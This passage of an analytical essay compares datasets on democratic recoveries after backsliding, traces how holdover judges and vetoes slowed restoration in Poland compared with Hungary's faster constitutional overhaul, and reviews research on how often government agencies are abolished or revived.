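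Unfinished cases can shift a rate just as far. Leininger and Lindberg wrote in a European Democracy Hub roundtable that 73% of the 64 declines that began in democracies during the past 30 years had come to a halt. Their own examples, eight declines that stopped before breakdown and 27 that reversed after it, make up only 35 of the 64, or 55%. Those 35 are 71% of the 49 declines with a known outcome, so the 73% seems to leave out declines still under way.

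Which figure to use in a forecast depends on what has already happened. Somer and McCoy's 16% fits a country whose elected government is still eroding its institutions. Once that government has lost an election, Kaufman's group of countries is the better match. Between a third and a half of them were back at roughly their old level of democracy in 2024. Bianchi and colleagues' rate applies only after a country has returned to its old level.

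### Sri Lanka, Zambia and Brazil in five counts

The same country can be a success in one dataset and a failure or an absence in another.

| Count | Sri Lanka | Zambia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues, data to 2022 | U-turn, 2005–2018 | U-turn, 2010–2022 | No turnaround yet |
| Bianchi and colleagues, data to 2022 | Not lasting, with four years of follow-up | Not lasting, with no follow-up | Outside the count, but an example of fragility |
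| Kaufman, data to 2024 | Not on the list of eroding democracies | On the list, but missing from the recovery table | Fully recovered (0.71, then 0.54, then 0.71) |
| Somer and McCoy, April 2026 | The only lasting recovery | Not among the four recoveries | Not among the four recoveries |
| *Democracy Report 2026* by Nord and colleagues, data to 2025 | Not among the ten current U-turns | U-turn, but slipping again | U-turn without a breakdown |

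The counts disagree most over Sri Lanka. In 2015, voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had weakened the courts and repressed journalists during his ten years in office. His successor, Maithripala Sirisena, promised to limit presidential power. In 2018, however, Sirisena tried to replace the prime minister with Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency a year later. Mass protests followed in 2022, and in 2024 voters elected a new president by a landslide.

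Bianchi and colleagues describe this as a failed recovery, while Somer and McCoy regard it as the only one that lasted. Somer and McCoy ask whether the score stays above its level before the decline, and Bianchi and colleagues ask whether it falls from its level at the end of the recovery. A country that climbs above its old level and then loses some of the gain passes the first test but fails the second. This probably explains the disagreement, along with the fact that data to 2022 could not have shown five good years after 2018.

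In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, who had been jailed under President Edgar Lungu on false treason charges, defeated him in 2021. The new government repealed the law that made it a crime to insult the president. The reforms then stalled, and the government stopped opposition parties from organising and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it. The data behind the 2024 count end in 2022, before most of these setbacks. Bianchi and colleagues' verdict on Zambia has held up, though they had no later scores to support it.

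In Kaufman's figures, Brazil's score is back at exactly its 2014 level, but Brazil is not one of Somer and McCoy's four. Its decline may not meet their rule of five straight years, or they may measure from a higher starting point. Poland is one of the four, although Kaufman puts its 2024 score at 0.62, far below its 0.82 in 2014. A limit on how far a score can fall in one year could explain this, if it excludes Poland's steepest years and so starts the episode from a lower score.

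Godoy and Perovano (2026), in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, accept the classification of Brazil as a U-turn but describe the recovery as partial. They find that Brazil has mostly restored earlier arrangements rather than changed whatever made the decline possible. They also note that the Supreme Court still conducts investigations that it opened without a request from prosecutors, a practice it adopted to counter attacks on democracy. None of these datasets covers Brazil's 2026 general election.

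### Failure or ordinary volatility

In a milder reading of their own result, Bianchi and colleagues write that recent U-turns at best resemble "regime volatility" and at worst come before another long decline. Volatility would reconcile their findings with V-Dem's optimism. V-Dem's Policy Brief 42 concludes that rulers now find it much harder to consolidate an autocracy, while Bianchi and colleagues found that democrats rarely consolidate their recoveries. Both can be true of a country where neither side stays in control, such as Moldova, Ukraine or North Macedonia. Each relapsed soon after a turnaround, then turned around again. V-Dem counts relapses separately, as bell-turns, so its U-turn figures show only the upward half of these movements.

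Democracies in general are not usually this volatile. Policy Brief 42 reports that 54% of them have had no decline since 1994, while 17 of the 19 restored democracies failed the five-year test. Even if all nine uncertain cases lasted, eight of the 19 (42%) would have failed within five years, nearly the share of all democracies (46%) that declined at any time in three decades. The tests differ, since the brief uses V-Dem's larger threshold, but the gap is wide. A country that has recently declined is much more likely than other democracies to decline again.

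Weak starting points explain some of this. Four of the countries that Kaufman counts as not recovered (Bolivia, North Macedonia, the Philippines and Ukraine) scored below 0.50 before their decline, so they had little established democracy to return to. But Poland, South Korea and the United States started between 0.79 and 0.85 and were still well below those scores in 2024, before the sharp American decline of 2025. Kaufman attributes this mainly to polarisation, which continued after the change of government and kept the defeated party strong. The elections that followed were very close. Yoon won in South Korea by less than 0.7 points in 2022, Donald Trump led by 1.5 points in the United States in 2024, and the candidate backed by Poland's former ruling party won the presidency in 2025 by 51% to 49%. Where elections are that close, a recovery has roughly even odds of surviving each one,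 every four or five years.

Bianchi and colleagues put more weight on incentives. A coalition that wins by promising to restore democracy inherits the enlarged powers of the government it replaced, and some of its members joined mainly to gain office. Zambia fits this account, and so does Sirisena's behavior in 2018. In the same roundtable as Youngs and Riedl, Carothers and Carrier examined recoveries in Brazil, Poland, Senegal and Zambia, and report that civil society groups raised alarms about the new leaders' conduct in all four. Foreign pressure on such governments has also weakened. By 2015 donors were spending more than $10 billion a year to support democracy, but the total has since dropped substantially.

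These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against the recoveries that lasted, and a test would be difficult with only two such cases since 1994. International factors can be only part of the explanation, because the mix of recovering countries also changed. The best-documented obstacle is that a new government inherits its predecessor's laws and its predecessor's appointees in the courts, the broadcasters and the prosecution service.

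## How laws and appointees left behind slow a restoration

An election removes a government within weeks, but the judges, prosecutors and media regulators it appointed usually serve fixed terms that continue for years. In October 2023 Poland voted out a party that had relied on such appointees, and Hungary did the same in April 2026. Both new governments set out to repair similar damage, and Hungary's has moved much faster.

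A governing party can make its changes hard to reverse before it loses power. Law and Justice (PiS), which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, put loyalists on the Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-member court that decides whether laws are constitutional. It took control of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, and lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age, which let it replace 40% of that court's judges. Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, which governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, could go further because it had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution. It extended "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, to subjects such as public finances and state assets. A Budget Council of Fidesz appointees could block the budget, which could lead to the dissolution of parliament.

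After the ruling party loses power, the president can veto the new government's repeal bills, the constitutional court can strike them down, and judges the old government chose decide how to apply the laws that survive. Holdovers leave when their terms end, but voters may replace one hostile president with another.

A new government that follows the rules may have to wait years for its predecessor's judges to leave. Judges on the Polish Tribunal serve nine years. Hungary's constitutional judges served 12 under Fidesz, so one who joined in 2025 could have stayed until 2037. A government that breaks the rules can act in days, but opponents can then challenge everything its irregular appointees decide, and a later government can cite the precedent. The court that would normally rule on whether a step was legal may itself be in dispute. A government with enough seats to amend the constitution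 can make these changes without breaking the law, though it still has to justify using that power against its opponents.

### Poland since December 2023

The fight over the Tribunal began in late 2015, when the outgoing parliament, led by the centrist Civic Platform, hurriedly elected five new judges in its final weeks (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*). The incoming PiS parliament refused to recognise any of them and elected five of its own. The Tribunal, where earlier appointees still had a majority, ruled that three of the original five were lawful, so only two of the PiS judges could take seats. PiS rejected the ruling and kept all five of its judges. When Donald Tusk of Civic Platform became prime minister in December 2023, the new government refused to recognise the Tribunal because of the three disputed seats.

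Tusk's government began with steps that needed no new law. It dismissed the heads of public television, radio and the state press agency, and when it met resistance, it put the companies into liquidation under ordinary company law, which let it install new managers. In January 2024 it removed the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski. In March the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed a resolution meant to deprive the Tribunal's rulings of effect. The Tribunal ruled against all three steps within the year (I-CONnect, *The Rise of Illiberal Militant Constitutionalism*), and the government ignored the rulings.

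These measures were quick and partly successful. Carothers and Carrier (2025) report in *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding* that public broadcasters no longer carry PiS propaganda, although observers find they now lean towards Tusk. The Stefan Batory Foundation, a pro-democracy group that helped draft the government's court reforms, criticised the liquidation as legally doubtful.

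Measures that needed a law have mostly failed. In March 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, proposed rebuilding the Tribunal through the Sejm resolution, two bills and constitutional amendments that would have started the court afresh. Only the resolution could pass without the president, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, blocked the legislation. Tusk lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto (Brussels Signal, *Polish president refuses PM Tusk's nomination of judges*, 2025), and amending the constitution takes two thirds.

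The Polish government's best chance to speed the restoration was the 2025 presidential election, but Karol Nawrocki, the candidate PiS backed, won. On 19 February 2026, he vetoed a bill to overhaul the National Council of the Judiciary, according to The European Conservative's *Nawrocki Vetoes Tusk’s Judicial Reform as Poland’s Rule-of-Law Clash Deepens* (2026). His five-year term lasts until 2030, beyond the parliamentary election due in 2027.

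The Council's nominations also created a problem in the ordinary courts. Polish and European courts have ruled that PiS's version of the Council was under political control, which puts in doubt the status of some 2,500 judges it nominated (Kosc 2025, *Polish President Nawrocki escalates rule-of-law clash with Tusk government*). Reformers disagree about whether to remove these judges, vet them one by one, make them compete again for their posts or leave them in place. Removing them all could unsettle the judgments they have issued since 2018, while leaving them in place would let PiS keep what it gained by changing the Council. The civil liberties network Liberties (2026) doubts that the government's proposals are compatible with constitutional and international guarantees. In November 2025 the Tribunal ruled that the government could not disqualify judges because of how they were appointed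 (ConstitutionNet 2025, *Poland's constitutional tribunal says government cannot disqualify controversially-appointed judges*). That month Nawrocki refused to appoint 46 judges, accusing them of supporting unconstitutional acts by the government.

Holdovers can also protect one another. Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS, became chief justice of the Tribunal in 2024. In February 2025 he announced a criminal investigation of the governing coalition for a "systemic coup d'état". The justice minister asked the Tribunal to lift Święczkowski's immunity so that he could face charges of abusing his powers as a prosecutor, but it refused (Notes from Poland, *President swears in Poland's first new constitutional court judges for four years*, 2026).

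### The count of seats on the Polish Tribunal

The coalition could replace PiS's appointees to the Tribunal as their terms ended, because the Sejm elects the Tribunal's judges. For more than two years it left the vacancies open. It did not recognise the court, and XYZ's *Constitutional Tribunal at a crossroads* adds that the coalition struggled to find candidates willing to join a bench dominated by PiS's appointees. By March 2026 six of the 15 seats were empty, and the Sejm filled all six.

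New judges take an oath before the president. On 1 April Nawrocki swore in two of the six new judges and refused to swear in the rest. On 9 April the other four took the oath in the Sejm before a notary, with four former chief justices present, but Święczkowski then turned them away from the court (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges*, 2026). In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered the Tribunal to admit them. The Tribunal rejected the order and, on 12 May, issued a ruling that in effect endorsed Nawrocki's refusal.

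The Sejm elected another judge in June, whom Nawrocki swore in. In September it elected Maciej Berek, a former minister in Tusk's government. By 4 October Nawrocki had still not set a date for Berek's oath, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026).

Less than three years after the change of government, Berek's election brought the number of judges elected by the new majority to eight of 15. But the Tribunal had admitted only three of them, so the PiS-era judges still outnumbered them seven to three. Waiting had given the new majority enough elected judges to control the Tribunal, but the president blocked this by declining to attend their oath, which *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls a largely ceremonial act.

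On 30 October the government's side stopped waiting, and the judges whom the Sejm had elected that year entered the building. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed the role of acting head on the grounds that she had the longest judicial experience. She suspended Święczkowski and the vice-president for 30 days for obstructing the court's work. Święczkowski's supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, and police kept him out (Notes from Poland, *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court*, 2026). Nawrocki, who had been flying to Senegal for a state visit, turned back. Overnight he pushed past judges standing in the doorway (Miller, *Polish president calls emergency talks*, 2026). On 27 November, two days before the 30 days ran out, the court announced that it was suspending Święczkowski, the chief justice, for 12 months (Notes from Poland, *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces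 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026).

Święczkowski and the opposition call the takeover a coup. *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal* (Schultz and Krzyżanowska, 2026) treats that charge as a fabrication and the takeover as an attempt to restore the court. The paper's case is strongest on the four judges, whom the Sejm had elected and the European Court had ordered the Tribunal to admit. The choice of Berek, whom the Polish press calls Tusk's "right-hand man", is harder to defend as part of an effort to take politics out of the court.

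Whoever is right, the takeover may not produce a court that both sides obey. Szczerbiak warns of "legal dualism", in which people's political loyalties determine whether they accept a judge's authority. Tusk's government spent almost three years ignoring a Tribunal run by its opponents, and PiS can now use the same excuse to ignore the new one.

Nearly three years after taking office, Poland's government has changed the leadership of the public media and the prosecution service, ended disciplinary cases against independent judges, and opened investigations of former PiS officials. The European Union had withheld recovery money from Poland but eased its measures as the government made these changes. But PiS's rules for the National Council of the Judiciary are still in force, the disputed judges are still in post, and two groups claim the leadership of the Tribunal.

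### Hungary since May 2026

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats on 12 April 2026. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) notes that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had almost the same result in 2022, with 54% of the vote and 67.8% of the seats. The electoral system that had kept Orbán's majority so large gave his opponent the same advantage, so Tisza can amend the constitution.

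Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. Gizińska's *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, is the main source for the changes below. Parliament adopted the limit on prime ministers in June and most of the other changes in mid-July, through the 17th amendment to the constitution.

| Institution | Under Fidesz | Since summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
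| Prime minister | No limit on time in office | Eight years at most, counting past terms, which rules out Orbán |
| President | Tamás Sulyok, in office when Fidesz lost | Term ended early; the successor serves until a new constitution, for five years at most |
| Constitutional Court | 12-year terms; little power to review budget and tax laws | Nine-year terms, an age limit of 70, full review of budget and tax laws, and a president whom the judges elect |
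| Supreme Court | Judges had less say in the choice of its president | Judges have a greater say |
| Cardinal laws | Two-thirds majority for public finances, state assets and sales of farmland | Ordinary majority for these subjects |
| Budget Council | Could veto the budget | No veto |
| Members of parliament | No limit on time in office | 12 years at most, counting past terms, from the next election |

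Four of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges, including its president, Péter Polt, lost their seats under the new rules. The prosecutor general, Gábor Bálint Nagy, resigned after Magyar repeatedly called for him to do so. The government replaced the public broadcaster's management, took its news programmes off the air for several days and showed an apology for years of propaganda instead. It also set up an office to recover public assets that Fidesz had transferred to private hands.

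The removal of Sulyok, which parliament approved on 13 July, drew the most criticism. Critics say that ending a president's term early undermines legal certainty and invites the next two-thirds majority to do the same. Each of the last two elections produced such a majority from little more than half the votes, so Fidesz could easily win the next such majority. Sadurski says Magyar is turning Fidesz's own weapons against it and considers the outcome for Hungarian democracy uncertain. Harangozó (2026) accepts that the new government is more democratic than Orbán's but asks whether it will restrain itself over the long term.

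The government replies that Sulyok had lost public confidence and failed as guardian of the constitution by accepting laws that weakened checks and balances. It says that Fidesz's appointees could have paralysed the state without an overhaul, and that the changes so far are only a first stage before a new constitution. It can also argue that much of the court reform restores rules from before 2012. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals dangerous but necessary, and notes that part of the EU money frozen under Orbán was close to expiring, which added financial pressure. Gizińska puts the total at stake at €16.4 billion.

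The government's argument that holdovers could paralyse it is strongest for the Budget Council, which could have brought down a parliament that voters had just elected. It is weaker for the president, who under the Hungarian constitution can send a law back to parliament or refer it to the Constitutional Court but cannot veto it for good. Poland's experience partly supports the government here, because few people expected a ceremonial oath to become a veto. The 12-year limit for members of parliament has little to do with holdovers, because voters choose these politicians. The limit, which Gizińska calls unprecedented in Europe, will stop many current Fidesz members from standing again.

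Magyar promised to consult widely on a president above party politics, then named the chess grandmaster Judit Polgár as his preferred candidate before the consultation had begun. Tisza's support in the polls fell for the first time. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka, a former judge at the European Court of Human Rights, who said on taking office that under Orbán "one party captured the state" (The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026)). Orbán's government cut short Baka's term as president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2011, much as Magyar's government has now cut short Sulyok's term.

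### How far two cases explain the difference in speed

Bodnar presented the plan for the Polish Tribunal less than three months after the government took office. Hungary's parliament passed the 17th amendment just over nine weeks after Magyar became prime minister. Both governments quickly worked out what they wanted, and nearly all of the difference in speed arose afterwards, when Poland's president would not sign the bills. This is good evidence that votes and vetoes determined how fast these two countries moved, rather than commitment or the difficulty of drafting.

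We cannot tell from Hungary and Poland alone how much a constitutional majority speeds up a restoration in general, because there are too many other differences between the two cases. A party that loses by 16 points, as Fidesz did, is weak in other ways too, and Orbán did not take up the seat he had won in parliament. PiS lost its majority in 2023 but kept the presidency and then won it again. Magyar's government also faced a deadline for EU money and could learn from more than two years of Polish experience.

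Two cases are also too few to show how often a new government wins a supermajority. In several of the countries that Kaufman studied, the elections after a period of erosion were very close, which suggests that most new governments in this position lack one. A forecaster who knows only that a hostile government has just lost should probably expect about as much obstruction as Poland's new government faced.

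Hungary changed the rules in nine weeks, but the other 11 constitutional judges kept their seats. All of them had joined the court under Fidesz, which governed for 16 years, longer than a judge's 12-year term. Hungary's recovery cannot count as durable until it has held for five years, in 2031 at the earliest. An election in 2030 could give another party two thirds of the seats.

### What helped or hindered in Brazil, Senegal and Zambia

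In April 2025, Carothers and Carrier compared Poland with three other countries where voters had removed a leader who undermined democracy. All four recoveries were still under way. They stress the "degree of institutionalisation", meaning how far the old government had turned its attacks on democracy into laws and institutions. PiS had done this thoroughly in the courts. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, had constantly insulted and threatened judges and journalists but had changed few of the rules.

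Restoration in Brazil was therefore easier to begin. The largest improvement under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who defeated Bolsonaro, was that the president stopped attacking the other institutions, which required no legislative approval. Lula could also dismiss many of the soldiers Bolsonaro had put in government jobs. Above all, the courts had stayed independent. In June 2023 Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for making false claims about the voting system, whereas Poland's Tribunal was shielding PiS's appointees.

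Measures that required legislation did no better in Brazil than in Poland. A constitutional amendment to move serving soldiers into the reserves if they run for office stalled in a conservative Congress, and several state governments kept Bolsonaro's military-run schools going after Lula tried to abolish them. Light damage is easier to repair, but Carothers and Carrier also found that new leaders put less effort into democratic reform where their predecessors had changed fewer institutions. Lula's party had little interest in such reform, and the economy and welfare took priority.

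In Senegal, the president could legally break a deadlock by dissolving parliament. Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidency in March 2024, but a coalition allied with his predecessor, Macky Sall, still controlled parliament and blocked Faye's plans. Faye dissolved parliament in September, as soon as the law allowed, and his party won a large majority in November, about eight months after his own election. Tusk could not remove the Polish veto this way, because it belongs to a president whom voters elect separately and for a fixed term.

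In Zambia, holdovers and vetoes explain much less of the delay. Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 and his party won a majority in parliament. The defeated party soon split over its leadership, so hardly anyone could obstruct the new government. It lifted bans on radio and television stations but kept the Public Order Act of 1955 and the 2021 cybercrime law, which the previous government had used against its critics, and police went on arresting opposition politicians under them. Like Bianchi and colleagues, Carothers and Carrier see a danger in the powers that new leaders inherit, and they add that voters with urgent economic worries may not reward a government for giving those powers up.

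In late 2024 Hichilema also dismissed three Constitutional Court judges on the recommendation of a judicial complaints commission. Critics saw the dismissals as a threat to the court's independence. Removing a predecessor's judges can be part of a restoration or the start of a new government's capture of the courts, and outsiders may need years to tell which.

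## How often government agencies are abolished and how often they return

The disputes in Poland and Hungary were about who sits in bodies that still exist. A hostile government can also abolish a body, leaving the next government nothing to take back. Researchers have counted how often agencies end, mostly in the United States and Britain, and their results imply annual rates from 0.3% to more than 7% of agencies. These studies have no comparable count of agencies that came back.

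### Why the first count found so few deaths

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies rarely disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the organizations within US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (15%) were gone by 1973.

If agencies face the same hazard h every year, the share that survive 50 years is e^(−50h). If that share is 0.85, then h = −ln(0.85) / 50, which is about 0.0033, or 0.3% a year. At that rate an agency would have even odds of lasting more than two centuries.

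The true abolition rate was certainly higher, because an agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973 appears in neither of Kaufman's lists. There were many such agencies. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) traced the 63 federal bodies that President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936, and found that 54% of them lasted no longer than 12 years. The agencies on the 1923 list had also already survived their early years, and many did work that no state can do without. Kaufman conceded that the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". The selection also left out agencies outside the executive departments, such as the independent commissions.

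*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) cites Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which would be 6%. But the 421 includes every agency on either list, and 246 of them appear only on the 1973 list. Those 246 were alive in 1973, so they could not have added to the deaths.

### Agencies created since 1946

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral and research bodies. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, and summaries have repeated that figure. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*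 gives the correct percentage, as does Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, which uses a slightly shorter list (250 of 423).

Calculating an annual hazard requires each agency's age, or at least the total number of years that all the agencies together were at risk. Lewis's statistical models cover 6,477 such agency-years, and the 251 deaths in them give a hazard of 3.9% a year, about twelve times Kaufman's. Converting the 59% as we did Kaufman's 15%, by spreading it over the 51 years from 1946 to 1997, gives only 1.7% a year. That method assumes that all the agencies existed from the start, but an agency created in 1995 was at risk for only two years.

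The same division works for two other studies.

| Study | Agencies | Ended | Agency-years | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Kaufman | 175 in US executive departments in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | Not given | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US bodies created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 | 1,854 | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 423 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 by 1997 | 6,477 | 3.9% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies | 420 between 1985 and 2008 | 5,713 | 7.4% |

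The British figure comes from *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) and is high partly because of what the study included. Advisory committees, which Lewis left out, make up nearly half of its agency-years. The study also included companies that the state owned briefly before selling them, such as the Eastern Electricity Board's successor, which lasted one year. The American range of 2.5% to 3.9% is therefore a better starting point for forecasting whether a regulator or statistics office will be abolished, with adjustments for the agency's age, its legal form and who is in power.

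### Whether opponents do the killing

Lewis's main finding was that an agency's hazard of termination is about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies are also about twice as likely to end when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, since nobody is left to defend them, and more than twice as likely in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government.

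An agency is at greatest risk of abolition when it was created under one party's full control and the other party then gains full control. Lewis estimated that this raises the risk by 236%, but seems to have added percentages that should be multiplied in this kind of model. The published coefficients imply that the risk is about 2.8 times what it would be if the agency's creators still held both branches. Lewis also estimated that such an agency is about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

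The agencies of the 1930s do not fit this pattern. Of those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had created them, partly because Democrats held power for most of the following two decades. The group also included Depression relief organisations, which lasted eight years on average and had less to do once the economy recovered. Supporters close agencies too, when the job is finished or when they want a larger agency. Lewis's count of terminated agencies includes four narcotics agencies that the government dissolved to create the Drug Enforcement Administration, and Lewis did not try to distinguish these from agencies closed by their opponents.

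The 3.9% figure is an average over every kind of ending in every kind of year, which matters when forecasting what a hostile government will do. It is too high an estimate of the chance that an agency's opponents will abolish it during ordinary politics, and too low once those opponents control both the presidency and Congress.

### The most dangerous age

An agency's risk of abolition also depends on its age. The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to be abolished, which would make the risk highest in the first year. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a different pattern. In their model, politicians who create an agency do not know whether it will prove competent or loyal, and they learn only from occasional bad news such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing an agency is expensive and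 hard to undo, so they wait. A single failure in the first year is seldom enough to act on. After several years, a bad agency has had enough failures to justify closing it, while one that has gone many years without trouble has earned trust and may never be closed. The risk of abolition should therefore start near zero, rise to a peak and then fall.

Carpenter and Lewis examined how an agency's risk of ending changes with age, using Lewis's data. After they removed temporary agencies and corrected some entries, 398 agencies remained, of which 227 (57%) had ended. The risk for surviving agencies peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly. It rose again at 28 years, but so few agencies were left by then that a handful of closures could have caused this. Carpenter and Lewis also fitted a curve that can only fall steadily or rise and then fall, depending on one parameter. They estimated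 that parameter at 0.74, and a value below 1 means a rise and then a fall. Their fitted curves peaked between five and 12 years.

The rise and fall in an agency's risk of closure as it ages is fairly well established, but the reason for it is less certain. The coalition that created the agency may take a few years to lose power. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party and still found the peak in risk, though they could not test whether rising running costs might produce it. They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government's deficit was large, even though politicians nearly always justify closures as savings. Their explanation is that a closure costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and favours to the agency's supporters.

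By this pattern, the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 are approaching the age at which agencies are most likely to be abolished, while a statistics office founded in the 1960s is well past it.

### Legal protection

Politicians who expect to lose power often try to protect an agency in advance. They can create it by statute, so that a president cannot close it alone. They can also give its leaders fixed terms, require that its board include members of both parties, or let it send its budget to Congress without White House review. Lewis's 2004 article found that such agencies live longer. By its estimates, creation by statute lengthens an agency's typical life by about 60%, and a party-balance rule roughly triples it. Fixed terms lengthen it by about half, but that result is only weakly significant. Regulatory agencies had a 48% chance of lasting fifty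 years, against 25% for other agencies.

Lewis argued that the protections work mainly by keeping an agency's decisions close to what Congress wants, because Congress changes its views more slowly than the presidency changes hands. But agencies with broad support may be the ones that get protection, and that support could also explain why they last. Lewis controlled for the type of work and for divided government at the time of creation, which weakens this objection without removing it. Agencies that Congress exempted from presidential reorganisation seem almost certain to survive, but this result is especially fragile because only one agency in that group ever ended, which leaves little data for an estimate.

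Boin and colleagues found that design mattered for the agencies of the 1930s, but that its effects changed over an agency's life. They concluded that the ability to adapt was as important as design. Adapting can also be dangerous. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent US agencies, 74 (52%) of which had ended by 2011, and recorded every change in their official statements of purpose. Agencies that changed their mission before Congress asked them to were more likely to end. Changing after Congress had passed a law was safest.

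### Britain, where one vote can abolish an agency

In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that the political distance between the government that created a body and the government of the day made no measurable difference to the body's risk of abolition. They had expected a large effect, with new parties in power abolishing the bodies their rivals had set up. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass whatever law it needs, and no separately elected president can stop it. Regulators were about half as likely to be abolished in a given year as bodies that represent the public or interest groups, which fits the idea that abolishing a regulator damages a government's standing with investors.

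The missing party effect has several possible explanations. British governments may not build their preferences into agencies as American ones do. Parties may avoid abolishing agencies for fear of retaliation when they next lose power. Or agencies may adapt enough to each new government that it has no need to abolish them. If the last is true, a low abolition rate is little evidence that agencies kept their independence.

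James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's direction and which Greasley and Hanretty had excluded. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and more so when the agency was in the news. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the bodies they replaced. These findings are compatible with Greasley and Hanretty's, because a new minister often belongs to the same party as the last one.

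### The work usually outlives the agency

All of these studies stop following an agency on the day it ends. Lewis took the American endings from an appendix to the government's directory. The appendix, titled *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* in its 1995 edition, also lists agencies that moved or were renamed. Lewis excluded these, but other researchers would not. *Organizational Demography* describes a view on which even a new name can count as a termination, and gives the example of the Dutch air traffic control service, which changed its name in 1998 to signal a more international role.

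Most agencies that count as abolished under Lewis's stricter rule still have their work continued elsewhere. According to the 2004 article, the government transfers an abolished agency's functions to other bodies in almost all cases. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board in the Department of Transportation to take over the remaining functions. The same Congress closed the National Biological Service, and most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, which closed in the same year, was an exception. Most of its functions ended, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

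Organisations end at a rate of 3.9% a year, but governments give up tasks at a much lower rate. For some plans the lower rate is the one that matters. A company that needs a railway regulator, for example, may not care which department houses it. Greasley and Hanretty object that an agency's reputation belongs to that agency and its record, so a successor with identical powers has to earn trust from the beginning. Agencies that count as survivors can also lose tasks. Britain's Food Standards Agency escaped abolition in 2010 but lost its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity to ministers. When horse meat turned up in ready meals a few years later, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to that change.

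These studies barely address whether the organisation itself returns. Carpenter and Lewis assume in their model that re-creating the same agency is "virtually impossible", but they did not test this. Greasley and Hanretty come closest to measuring it. They recorded a "refounding" when a British body vanished from the official lists for at least two years and then reappeared under the same or a similar name, but they do not report how many there were. Their results hardly changed when they excluded these bodies or treated them as never having closed, which suggests that there were few.

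### The Office of Technology Assessment

Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the best-known American case, have gone on for three decades without success. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed it, officially to trim Congress's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis say many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Nobody had acted on that complaint while Democrats ran Congress.

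Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but left the 1972 law in force, so reviving the office would take only a line in a spending bill. The House of Representatives voted down amendments to fund it in 2014 and 2018. In 2019, after Democrats regained control of the House, its appropriations committee proposed $6 million for a restart, but the final budget left it out. OTA was never fully abolished in law, but it has done no work since 1995.

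Other bodies have taken over part of the job of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which weakens the case for reopening it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That year, a review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing bodies instead of reopening OTA.

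OTA alone is not enough to estimate how often closed agencies return. If closed agencies had a 5% chance of reopening each year, about one in five would still be closed after thirty years, so one agency staying closed that long is consistent with fairly frequent revivals.

### USAID

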